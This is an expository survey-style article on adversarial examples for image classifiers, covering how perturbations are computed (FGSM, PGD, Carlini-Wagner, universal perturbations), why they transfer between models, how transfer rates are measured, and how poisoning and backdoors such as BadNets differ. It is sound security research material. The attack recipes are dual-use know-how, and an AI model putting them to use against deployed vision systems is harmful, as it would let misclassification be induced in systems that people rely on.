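# Adversarial examples built against particular models, why they transfer, and how data-level vulnerabilities differ

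## Classifiers, perturbations and what an attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, though a person would still classify it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to a set of photographs that caused AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, to label every one an ostrich. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the practice back further, to a paper from 1988 and to work in 2004 on getting spam past simple filters.

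Szegedy and colleagues computed each change using one particular network, but a fair share of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on entirely separate images. This suggests that the weakness is more than a quirk of one network's training. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of it comes from individual models and how much from the data they are trained on. Some now search the data directly for exploitable patterns, without targeting a model.

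### A three-pixel classifier

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and returns a score for each class. Picture one whose inputs are strips of three grey pixels, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and whose classes are "day" and "night". For a strip (x₁, x₂, x₃) it computes

day score = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − 3

and it holds the night score at 0. The strip (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) gets a day score of 0.4. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, here 60% for day and 40% for night, and the classifier outputs the more probable class. The numbers 4, −2, 4 and −3 are the model's parameters, which training sets.

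A network that classifies photographs has the same outward form, but it uses many layers of arithmetic instead of the single line above. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as a function from n pixel values to m class probabilities. A colour image of height h and width w has 3hw values, and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes.

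The loss measures how badly the model does on one labelled input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If the correct class for the strip is day, its loss is 0.51. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the training data. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss on a given input. The input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, shows which way to change each pixel. For this strip it is about (−1.6, 0.8, −1.6), so darkening either outer pixel raises the loss, and brightening the middle one raises it half as fast.

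Strips with a day score of exactly 0 lie on the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. For this classifier, the boundary is a plane through the cube of all possible strips. In a deep network, the boundary is curved and the input gradient varies between images, so the gradient at one image is only a local guide to where the boundary lies.

### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation is the change added to the clean input, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the rules of the attack allow. To compare changes one needs a norm, a way of turning a list of pixel changes into a single size. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

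- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) it is 0.05.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the same perturbation it is about 0.087.

The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. The perturbation (−0.08, 0, 0), which changes only one pixel, has size 0.08 under both norms, so it is larger than the first perturbation under ℓ∞ and smaller under ℓ2. The first perturbation works as an attack here because it turns the strip into (0.55, 0.55, 0.45), whose day score is −0.1, and the label flips to night. The one-pixel change fails because it leaves the score at 0.08, and the label stays day.

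A value of ε therefore means little without its norm. A budget of 0.05 is enough to flip this strip under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 it can lower the day score by at most 0.3, which is too little to flip it. The pixel scale also matters, because a change of 8 on the 0–255 scale that image files use is about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Older figures need particular care. For example, Szegedy and colleagues report "distortion" as a root-mean-square average over pixels, so their 0.058 for one network on handwritten digits of 784 pixels corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6.

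The budget ε is a rough substitute for human judgement. Keeping it small is supposed to guarantee that a person would give the perturbed image the same label as the clean one, but Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Some successful attacks change the image so little that the choice of measure hardly matters. In one case, they made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see.

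A perturbation is adversarial because of its direction, not just its size, and the input gradient supplies that direction. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed against a network reduced its accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of that strength.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, so their examples lie just across the decision boundary. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) fixes the budget ε in advance and looks for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most. Its examples lie well beyond the boundary, and the model misclassifies them more confidently. This difference matters when someone tries the examples on another model.

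### Which mistake the attacker is after

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, the target class. The two are the same when the only classes are day and night. With 1,000 classes, the difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. Getting a photograph of one dog breed classified as a similar breed is much easier than getting it classified as an ostrich. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

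They also point out that if a classifier is right on only 80% of clean images, an attacker can "succeed" on the other 20% without perturbing them at all. The usual remedy is to start from inputs that the model classifies correctly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, found that evaluations generally assume this.

The term "adversarial example" is used in more than one way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* defines it as a modified input that causes an error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) requires only that the modification be intended to cause an error, so a model may still classify the example correctly. The second definition is useful when an attacker computes an example on one model and tries it on another, because the input is still an adversarial example even if the second model classifies it correctly.

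### What the attacker has to work with

Computing the input gradient for the day strip required the numbers 4, −2 and 4. The setting is white-box if the attacker has the parameters of the victim model, which is the model the attack is supposed to fool. Few real attackers have this access. The main reason to study the white-box setting anyway, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

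An attacker without those parameters can use a surrogate, a different model whose parameters the attacker can inspect. In the procedure Demontis and colleagues describe, the attacker collects data resembling the victim's training data, trains a surrogate on them, computes adversarial examples against the surrogate and submits them to the victim. An example that also fools the victim has transferred. The attacker can skip the training by downloading a ready-made surrogate, but Suya and colleagues observe that this also introduces hidden knowledge. If the downloaded model was trained on data much like the victim's, the attacker benefits from that overlap without having any data.

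Some attackers can query the victim model and see its outputs. How much this helps depends on whether the model returns probabilities for every class, probabilities for the top few, or just a label. With full probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change. With only labels, one early method moved along the decision boundary by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also use the outputs as training labels for a surrogate, so in practice the query and transfer settings overlap.

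The remaining kind of attacker has only data. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, call this a non-adaptive black-box attack, in which the attacker first trains a local model on the data and then attacks that model. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker has a dataset and knows the victim's general class of functions, but may not query the victim. Li and Guo (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, restricted the attacker further, to some tens of examples from the same problem domain and no access to the victim's training set. They trained small image-reconstruction models on these examples and used the models to compute perturbations. These cut the average accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.4%, about as low as an attack using a full pretrained face-recognition model did.

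So an attacker who has only data usually still uses a model, training a surrogate on the data and computing the perturbation from its gradients. Among attacks that had neither queries nor data overlapping with the victim's, Suya and colleagues found only one exception, which altered the frequency content of images and used no pretrained model. An attack that computes a perturbation directly from dataset statistics is therefore unusual. What the attacker computes the perturbation from is a separate question from what the attacker knows.

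The term "black box" does not reliably indicate what an attacker knows or can do. Demontis and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot query the victim model, while Vassilev and colleagues define black-box evasion by the attacker's ability to query it.

### Attacks on a finished model and tampering with its training

The attacks described so far, which the security literature calls evasion, alter only the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a faulty model. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only add new examples from those who can modify existing ones.

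In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data and later uses a trigger to cause the error. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image carrying the patch. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test inputs. Their taxonomy also includes "targeted poisoning", where "targeted" refers to the few inputs on which the attacker wants an error, rather than to the target class described above.

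A case between these involves no tampering. A model can learn a pattern from ordinary data that works much like a planted patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls such weaknesses in clean models "natural vulnerabilities" and avoids "natural trojans", because a trojan implies that somebody meant to put it there. Such a pattern is also commonly called a "natural backdoor". Planted and natural backdoors differ in how the data were produced, but the data themselves may not show that difference. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features.

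A data-level vulnerability is a weakness that comes from the structure of the training data, whether or not someone planted it. Models trained on the same data tend to share it. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) derives unplanted vulnerabilities, called statistical adversaries, from label-linked patterns in ImageNet.

### Two meanings of "model-specific"

Mandal and colleagues contrast their work with "model-specific adversarial attacks", which can mean either that the attacker computed the perturbation from one particular model or that the perturbation works on only one model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, uses the second meaning when it distinguishes "model-specific weaknesses" from the fundamental ones that transferable attacks exploit.

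The three-pixel classifier shows how the readings come apart. Its perturbation (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) came from its own gradient. Now take two more classifiers that also label the original strip as day:

| Classifier | Day score | Clean strip | Perturbed strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, source of the perturbation | 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − 3 | 0.4 (day) | −0.1 (night) |
| B | 5x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 3.7 | 0.3 (day) | −0.15 (night) |
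| C | 2x₁ + 6x₂ − 2x₃ − 2.9 | 0.3 (day) | 0.6 (day) |

The perturbation is model-specific in the first sense regardless of its effect on B and C. It is not model-specific in the second sense, because it also fools B. On C, it makes the correct answer more secure.

Perturbations built against one model sometimes work on others. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) computes perturbations from one trained model and, in a separate experiment, finds that they transfer to others, most strongly to models with the same type of architecture. The attack on self-driving software in *Off the Rails* (2026) is closer to being model-specific both in how it is built and in where it works. For each of four driving models, the paper computes one universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every camera frame, and tests it unchanged on the other three. Transfer between different families of architecture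 was close to zero, with partial success only inside one family. Perturbations can also be designed not to transfer, as in work by Nakkiran cited in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

The ambiguity matters for any claim that a vulnerability comes from the data. Showing that a pattern fools several models distinguishes it from a model-specific attack only under the second reading, because perturbations computed from a single model often fool several models too. From here on, "model-specific" has only the first meaning, that the attacker computed the perturbation from one particular model, whether or not it also fools others.

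## How an attack is computed from one model's gradients

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how the loss changes with each parameter. Extending this calculation back to the pixels gives the input gradient. An attacker who has the model can get this gradient for any image with roughly the computation of one training step. Decision trees and random forests have no such gradient, but Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker can run a gradient attack on a differentiable surrogate instead.

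### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x and a target class l, and looked for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where f(x + r) is the label that the network gives to the perturbed image. The condition on the label is the awkward part. A label jumps at the decision boundary and is constant everywhere else, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

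minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels

The loss here is the one for the target class, so lowering it makes the network more confident in l. The constant c sets the price of distance. If c is close to zero, the solution can be very far from x, and if c is very large, the solution is x itself. The attacker solves the problem for a series of values and keeps the largest c that still produces the target label. (The paper asks for the smallest c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.)

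The attack used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. If the loss were convex, so that any local minimum was also the global minimum, L-BFGS would find the closest adversarial example. A deep network's loss has many local minima that are not global, so the attack finds an adversarial example that is close to the original image but not provably the closest.

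For the three-pixel classifier of the previous section, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary can be computed exactly. The boundary is a plane, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular, which gives the perturbation (−0.044, 0.022, −0.044). This points in the opposite direction to the weight vector (4, −2, 4). Its ℓ2 length, 0.067, is the day score of 0.4 divided by the weight vector's length of 6. At a given score, smaller weights therefore mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

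Szegedy and colleagues saw this effect in three linear digit classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. As the penalty rose, the average distortion needed to fool the classifier on every image went from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, but the test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

The L-BFGS attack is slow, since it solves a whole optimisation problem for every image and every trial value of c. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient calculation. They fixed a budget ε under the ℓ∞ norm and asked which perturbation within it would raise the loss most if the loss were linear near x. On that assumption each pixel contributes separately, in proportion to its entry in the gradient. The best choice is then to move every pixel by the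 full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The day strip has the gradient (−1.6, 0.8, −1.6), whose signs are −, + and −. At ε = 0.05, the method therefore gives (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05), which is the perturbation in the table of classifiers A, B and C.

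FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Classifier B's weights differ from A's but have the same signs, so FGSM produces the same perturbation for both, although their shortest perturbations point in different directions. For classifier C, it produces (−0.05, −0.05, 0.05).

Most of the 2014 experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits after a change of 0.25 per pixel. Changes of that size raised the error rate of a logistic regression model, which turns a linear score into a probability, from 1.6% to 99% on telling 3s from 7s. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed images from CIFAR-10,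 a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

FGSM is much better at making a model misclassify an image than at making it predict a chosen wrong class. The targeted version moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. Carlini and Wagner tried both versions on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, using whatever ε worked. The untargeted attack succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.004 per pixel. The targeted attack succeeded 2% of the time with a random target class and never with the hardest targets.

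### The linear explanation and its limits

Goodfellow and colleagues developed FGSM from their argument that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

Take a linear score with n inputs and weights w₁ to wₙ. A perturbation η changes the score by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. If no input may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from giving each change the sign of its weight. Each term is then ε times the absolute value of a weight, and if those absolute values average m, the total is

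ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.02 and a budget of 0.05, each input moves the score by 0.001 on average, and together they move it by 1.0. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, the expected movement is zero. If all the weights also have the same absolute value, the standard deviation is ε·m·√n, or 0.05 × 0.02 × 31.6, which is about 0.03. The two perturbations have the same size under both norms, but the aligned one moves the score about 32 times as far as a typical random one.

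Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the total grows with n while the ℓ∞ size stays the same. That growth depends on m staying constant, but a model with more inputs may have smaller weights. The advantage over random signs is independent of m and, with equal weights, equals √n, or about 518 for the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input image.

This also explains why training with random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

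For logistic regression the argument is exact, and FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Applying the argument to deep networks also requires assuming that they are close to linear around ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this assumption by noting that designers favour near-linear components, such as the ReLU (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), because they are easier to train. They also took FGSM's success against deep networks as evidence for the assumption, and used it to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

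Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the premise in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line passes from one region to the next. They ran it on lines from test images to FGSM examples that the network classified differently. If an image and its adversarial example were in the same region, the line between them would cross no boundaries.

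The gradient-sign lines had many crossings, and more per unit of length than lines in random directions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of gradient-sign to random crossings per unit of length was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. So for at least a quarter of the images, the gradient-sign line had slightly fewer crossings per unit of length than the random one.

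The number of regions alone does not show how much the gradient changes, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, because neighbouring regions could have nearly the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients in the regions along the line. The mean error was above 250%, far too large for the gradient at the clean image to describe the network over that distance.

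A measurement by Carlini and Wagner seems to conflict with this. They moved in a straight line from each clean image to an adversarial example made with their own attack, and recorded the target class's score before the softmax. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because the gradient may change a great deal as the line crosses many regions while its component along the line stays fairly steady. A correlation of 0.9 is also weak evidence of linearity, since x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1.

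The linear account therefore shows that adversarial examples do not require nonlinearity and that many tiny changes can add up when they are aligned, but it does not accurately describe what a deep network computes between an image and its FGSM counterpart. FGSM can still succeed because the loss only has to rise far enough between the two, whether or not it rises linearly.

### Many small steps

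If the gradient changes along the way, the attacker can recompute it. Kurakin and colleagues did this by repeating the FGSM step on a smaller scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the method in depth under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under ℓ∞ it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the clean image.
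2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its clean value back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with xᵗ for the image after t rounds and Π for the projection in step 4, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

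Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.60, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.02, and the attack starts from the clean image. If the gradient's sign keeps making the pixel darker, its value goes to 0.58, then 0.56, then 0.54, which the projection raises to 0.55. If the sign flips in a later round, the pixel moves back up, a correction that FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step. Under ℓ2, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. The method increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss.

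The extra steps make the most visible difference against networks trained to resist attack. One such CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Against an ordinary network, a single step may be nearly enough. FGSM reduced a normally trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

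In these experiments, Mądry and colleagues also found that the linear approximation holds better at small budgets, where the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find much the same examples as PGD. As the perturbations grew, they aligned less and less with the gradient at the clean image, and some pointed against it.

For a given image, PGD climbs the model's loss, and its random starting point determines which of many similarly high peaks it reaches. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90°. They took the clustering as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare higher peaks.

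### Working with the scores before the softmax

All the attacks described so far fail if the gradient of the loss vanishes, which can happen even when adversarial examples are close by. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner tested, has this effect. The developer divides the network's scores by a large constant T before the softmax during training, and removes the division afterwards. With T = 100, the average sum of the scores' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The softmax then gives one class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the L-BFGS attack and FGSM fail.

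Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the scores themselves, called logits. With Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i at the perturbed image x′, and t for the target class, they defined

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The difference inside the brackets is the amount by which the target trails its strongest rival. It reaches zero when the two are level. The constant κ is the lead that the attacker wants the target to have, and is zero in the basic attack. The attacker then minimises

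‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

The constant c multiplies the second term, and the attacker searches for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep the pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w without constraints. They also ran the attack from several starting points near the image.

The choice of f matters on ordinary networks too. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target averaged about one millionth at the clean image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the optimisation is therefore far too large later, and the search finds an easy misclassification instead of one close to the clean image. The gradient of a difference between logits is steadier.

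The attack succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. For digits with random target classes, the average ℓ2 distance was 2.2, compared with 1.76 without the defence. Distillation had hidden the gradient but left the decision boundary almost as close as before. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack may only have used the wrong quantity from the model.

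On Inception v3, the ℓ∞ version of the attack reached every random target with an average change of 0.006, while the repeated sign method reached 99% with an average change of 0.01. Single-step FGSM reached only 2%, so most of the improvement in success rate seems to come from recomputing the gradient. The better objective seems mainly to reduce the size of the change.

### Minimum distance and maximum confidence

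*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts attacks into fixed-budget ones, such as FGSM and PGD, and minimum-norm ones, such as those of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner. A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate at a perturbation budget ε, while a minimum-norm attack that always succeeds gives a distance between the original input and the adversarial example.

Two papers give fixed-budget attacks opposite names. Demontis and colleagues call them "maximum-confidence" because they maximize the model's confidence in the wrong label. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence" because they minimize the model's confidence in the right one.

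A minimum-distance example moves the input just far enough to reach one model's boundary, so a small shift in that boundary can undo it. Suppose retraining changes the day-and-night classifier's constant from −3 to −2.95. The clean strip's day score rises to 0.45. The shortest perturbation for the old version lowers the score by 0.4, to 0.05, so the label stays day. The FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.05 lowers it by 0.5, which flips the label to night.

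Demontis and colleagues used maximum-confidence attacks in their transfer experiments for this reason. These examples transfer better partly because they involve larger changes. The constant κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack controls the trade-off between confidence and perturbation size. Raising κ from 0 to 0.5 requires the night score to lead by 0.5, and the length of the shortest perturbation of the original strip rises from 0.067 to 0.15. A comparison of how well two attacks transfer therefore needs to hold perturbation size fixed, or it may mostly measure the difference in size.

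### One perturbation for many images

Each method so far computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such patterns by starting with a blank pattern v and going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever adding v did not change the model's label for an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would take that image, with v added, to the decision boundary. They added this change to v and then projected v back to the allowed size. They went through the set repeatedly until v fooled the model on a large enough share of the images.

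The attacker still needs one model's gradients to build the pattern. After that, fooling the model on a new image takes only an addition.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images to compute patterns for six ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. On 50,000 images not used in the computation, the patterns fooled the networks between 77.8% and 93.7% of the time, depending on the network. These rates count every image whose label changed, including those the network had misclassified from the start. When computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the pattern for GoogLeNet still fooled it on more than 30% of new images.

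They then tried each pattern on the other five networks, which it fooled on 39.2% to 74.0% of images. The rates were highest between similar designs. For instance, the pattern from VGG-19 fooled the closely related VGG-16 on 73.5% of images and GoogLeNet on 53.6%.

Random vectors with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 fooled only 10%, but this is not quite a fair baseline for the cross-network figures, because a pattern that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 10 has an ℓ2 length of about 3,900. A perturbation that works on many images also does not necessarily work on many models. The perturbations in *Off the Rails* were universal in the same sense, but they barely transferred between different families of driving models.

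Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that universal perturbations exist because the decision boundary runs in similar directions near different images. For each of many images, they computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, which is at right angles to it. A small number of directions accounted for much of the variation among these perturbations. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 leading directions fooled the model on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random vector.

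The shared structure allows many different universal perturbations. Processing the images in a different order produced perturbations for the same network that were almost at right angles to one another. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network VGG-F further on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%, and repeating the process did not lower the rate further.

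The patterns also pushed most fooled images into a few dominant classes, although nobody had specified a target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images. Their experiments do not separate the effects of the training data and the network's design on this geometry.

### Worst-case directions and random noise

Engineers sometimes use adversarial attacks as a test, one that takes little computation, of whether a model will withstand ordinary disturbances. The linear argument gives a reason to doubt this test, because a random perturbation hardly lines up with the weights. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) compared random perturbations with attacks on modern image classifiers. For each correctly classified image, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random perturbations and counted the image as a failure if any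 of them changed the label. Even so, failures were much rarer than under attack, except at large budgets.

Rossolini then asked how closely noise has to align with the adversarial direction before it causes errors. The method adds a multiple of v, the direction found by an attack, to Gaussian noise and rescales the result to the size of the original perturbation. A multiple of zero gives ordinary random noise, and a very large one gives the attack itself. On ImageNet, Rossolini's reference setting for slightly biased noise uses a multiple of about 19. Because an ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, this noise is still almost at right angles to v, with a cosine of about 0.05.

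The table gives results for ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, on a sample of 2,000 images.

| Attack | Budget | Success of the attack itself | Errors under slightly biased noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | 3.1% |
| FGSM | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | ℓ2, 2.0 | 100% | 6.9% |
| FGSM | ℓ2, 2.0 | 88.3% | 20.0% |

The ℓ∞ rows exaggerate the gap somewhat, because scaling Gaussian noise until its largest value equals ε changes most pixels by much less than ε, whereas FGSM generally changes every pixel by ε. The ℓ2 rows do not have this problem and show the same pattern.

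A successful PGD attack proves that the model misclassifies at least one input within the perturbation budget, which is what matters if an attacker can choose the input. It gives little information about how often noise of that size would cause an error. FGSM succeeds on fewer images than PGD, but the directions it finds have more misclassified inputs around them.

The apparent width of the failing region also depends on the attack. Rossolini designed an attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image to favour directions surrounded by other failures. On the same network, at the ℓ∞ budget, it succeeded on 99.5% of images. Under the biased noise, it produced errors on 17.8% of images, almost six times the figure for PGD. The images most at risk from nearly random noise were mainly those the network already classified with low confidence.

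Tolerance to noise may be a poor guide to transfer. PGN, an attack designed to transfer well between architectures, produced errors on only 8.0% of images under the biased noise at the same budget, well below FGSM's rate.

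## How often adversarial examples fool models they were not built for

Published transfer rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because models and attacks really do differ and partly because researchers do not all calculate the rate over the same set of inputs.

### Which inputs count

Let F be the surrogate, G the victim, x an input with correct label y, and A(x) the adversarial example computed from F. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability:

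P[ G(A(x)) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(A(x)) ≠ y ]

The condition after the bar restricts the count to inputs whose clean version both models classify correctly and on which the attack fools the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of those inputs on which the adversarial example also fools the victim. For a targeted attack with target class t, an input counts only if the surrogate outputs t for the adversarial example, and the example transfers only if the victim also outputs t.

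Suppose someone perturbs 100 images, with these results:

| Group of images | Number | Victim wrong on the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right on the clean image, attack fools the surrogate | 50 | 10 |
| Both models right on the clean image, attack fails on the surrogate | 20 | 0 |
| Only the surrogate right on the clean image, attack fools the surrogate | 10 | 10 |
| Surrogate wrong on the clean image | 20 | 15 |

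With no filter, the rate is 35% (35 of 100). Under the full rule, only the first row counts, and the rate is 20% (10 of 50). The victim gets 25 images in the last two rows wrong. If it also misclassifies the clean versions of those images, the attack caused only 10 of its 35 errors.

Dividing those 10 by all 100 images gives a third figure, 10%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* advises against using this joint probability to compare settings, because it also varies with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate.

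The choice of rule can change which attack seems to transfer best. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, computed examples from one Inception v3 network and tried them on another that differed only in its random starting parameters and the order of its training images. They published both a filtered and an unfiltered rate, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale:

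| Attack | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 52% |
| FGSM in many small steps | 46% | 51% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

Inception v3, the surrogate, misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images, and those errors account for most of the 32%. Out of 1,000 images, it classifies about 780 correctly, and the third attack fools it on nearly all of them. Thirteen per cent of 780 is about 100, so the remaining 220 or so errors must come mainly from images that the surrogate had already misclassified without any perturbation. The filter raises the rate for FGSM, because that attack often fails on the surrogate and the filter drops those failures.

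Kurakin and colleagues explain that each rate describes a different attacker. The filtered rate fits one who checks every example on the surrogate before using it, and the unfiltered rate fits one who perturbs every available image without checking the results. Their filter doesn't test whether the victim classifies the original image correctly, so even the 13% may include images that the victim would have misclassified anyway. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) added that condition in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, which gives the full rule above. That rule is suited to studying what two models have in common.

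A perturbation derived from dataset statistics is made without a surrogate model, so its success rate is computed over all clean inputs that the victim model classifies correctly. This rate is not directly comparable with one computed only over examples that fooled a surrogate.

Filtering also does not remove images that are easy to disturb. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adding non-adversarial noise changed at least one model's prediction for about half of the source images (9,615). A test set with many such images will produce a high transfer rate for almost any perturbation, so random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation is a useful control.

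### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues included that control in the first experiments on transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained three small networks. Two had different designs and shared the first half. The third had the same design as one of these but learned from the second half. The table shows the errors that examples computed from the first network caused on the other two:

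| Perturbation | Same half, different design | Other half, same design |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools the first network (average 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The perturbation sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel on the 0–1 scale. The error rates include digits that the networks misclassified even without perturbation, but these were only about 2% of the test digits, so excluding them would have changed the larger rates little.

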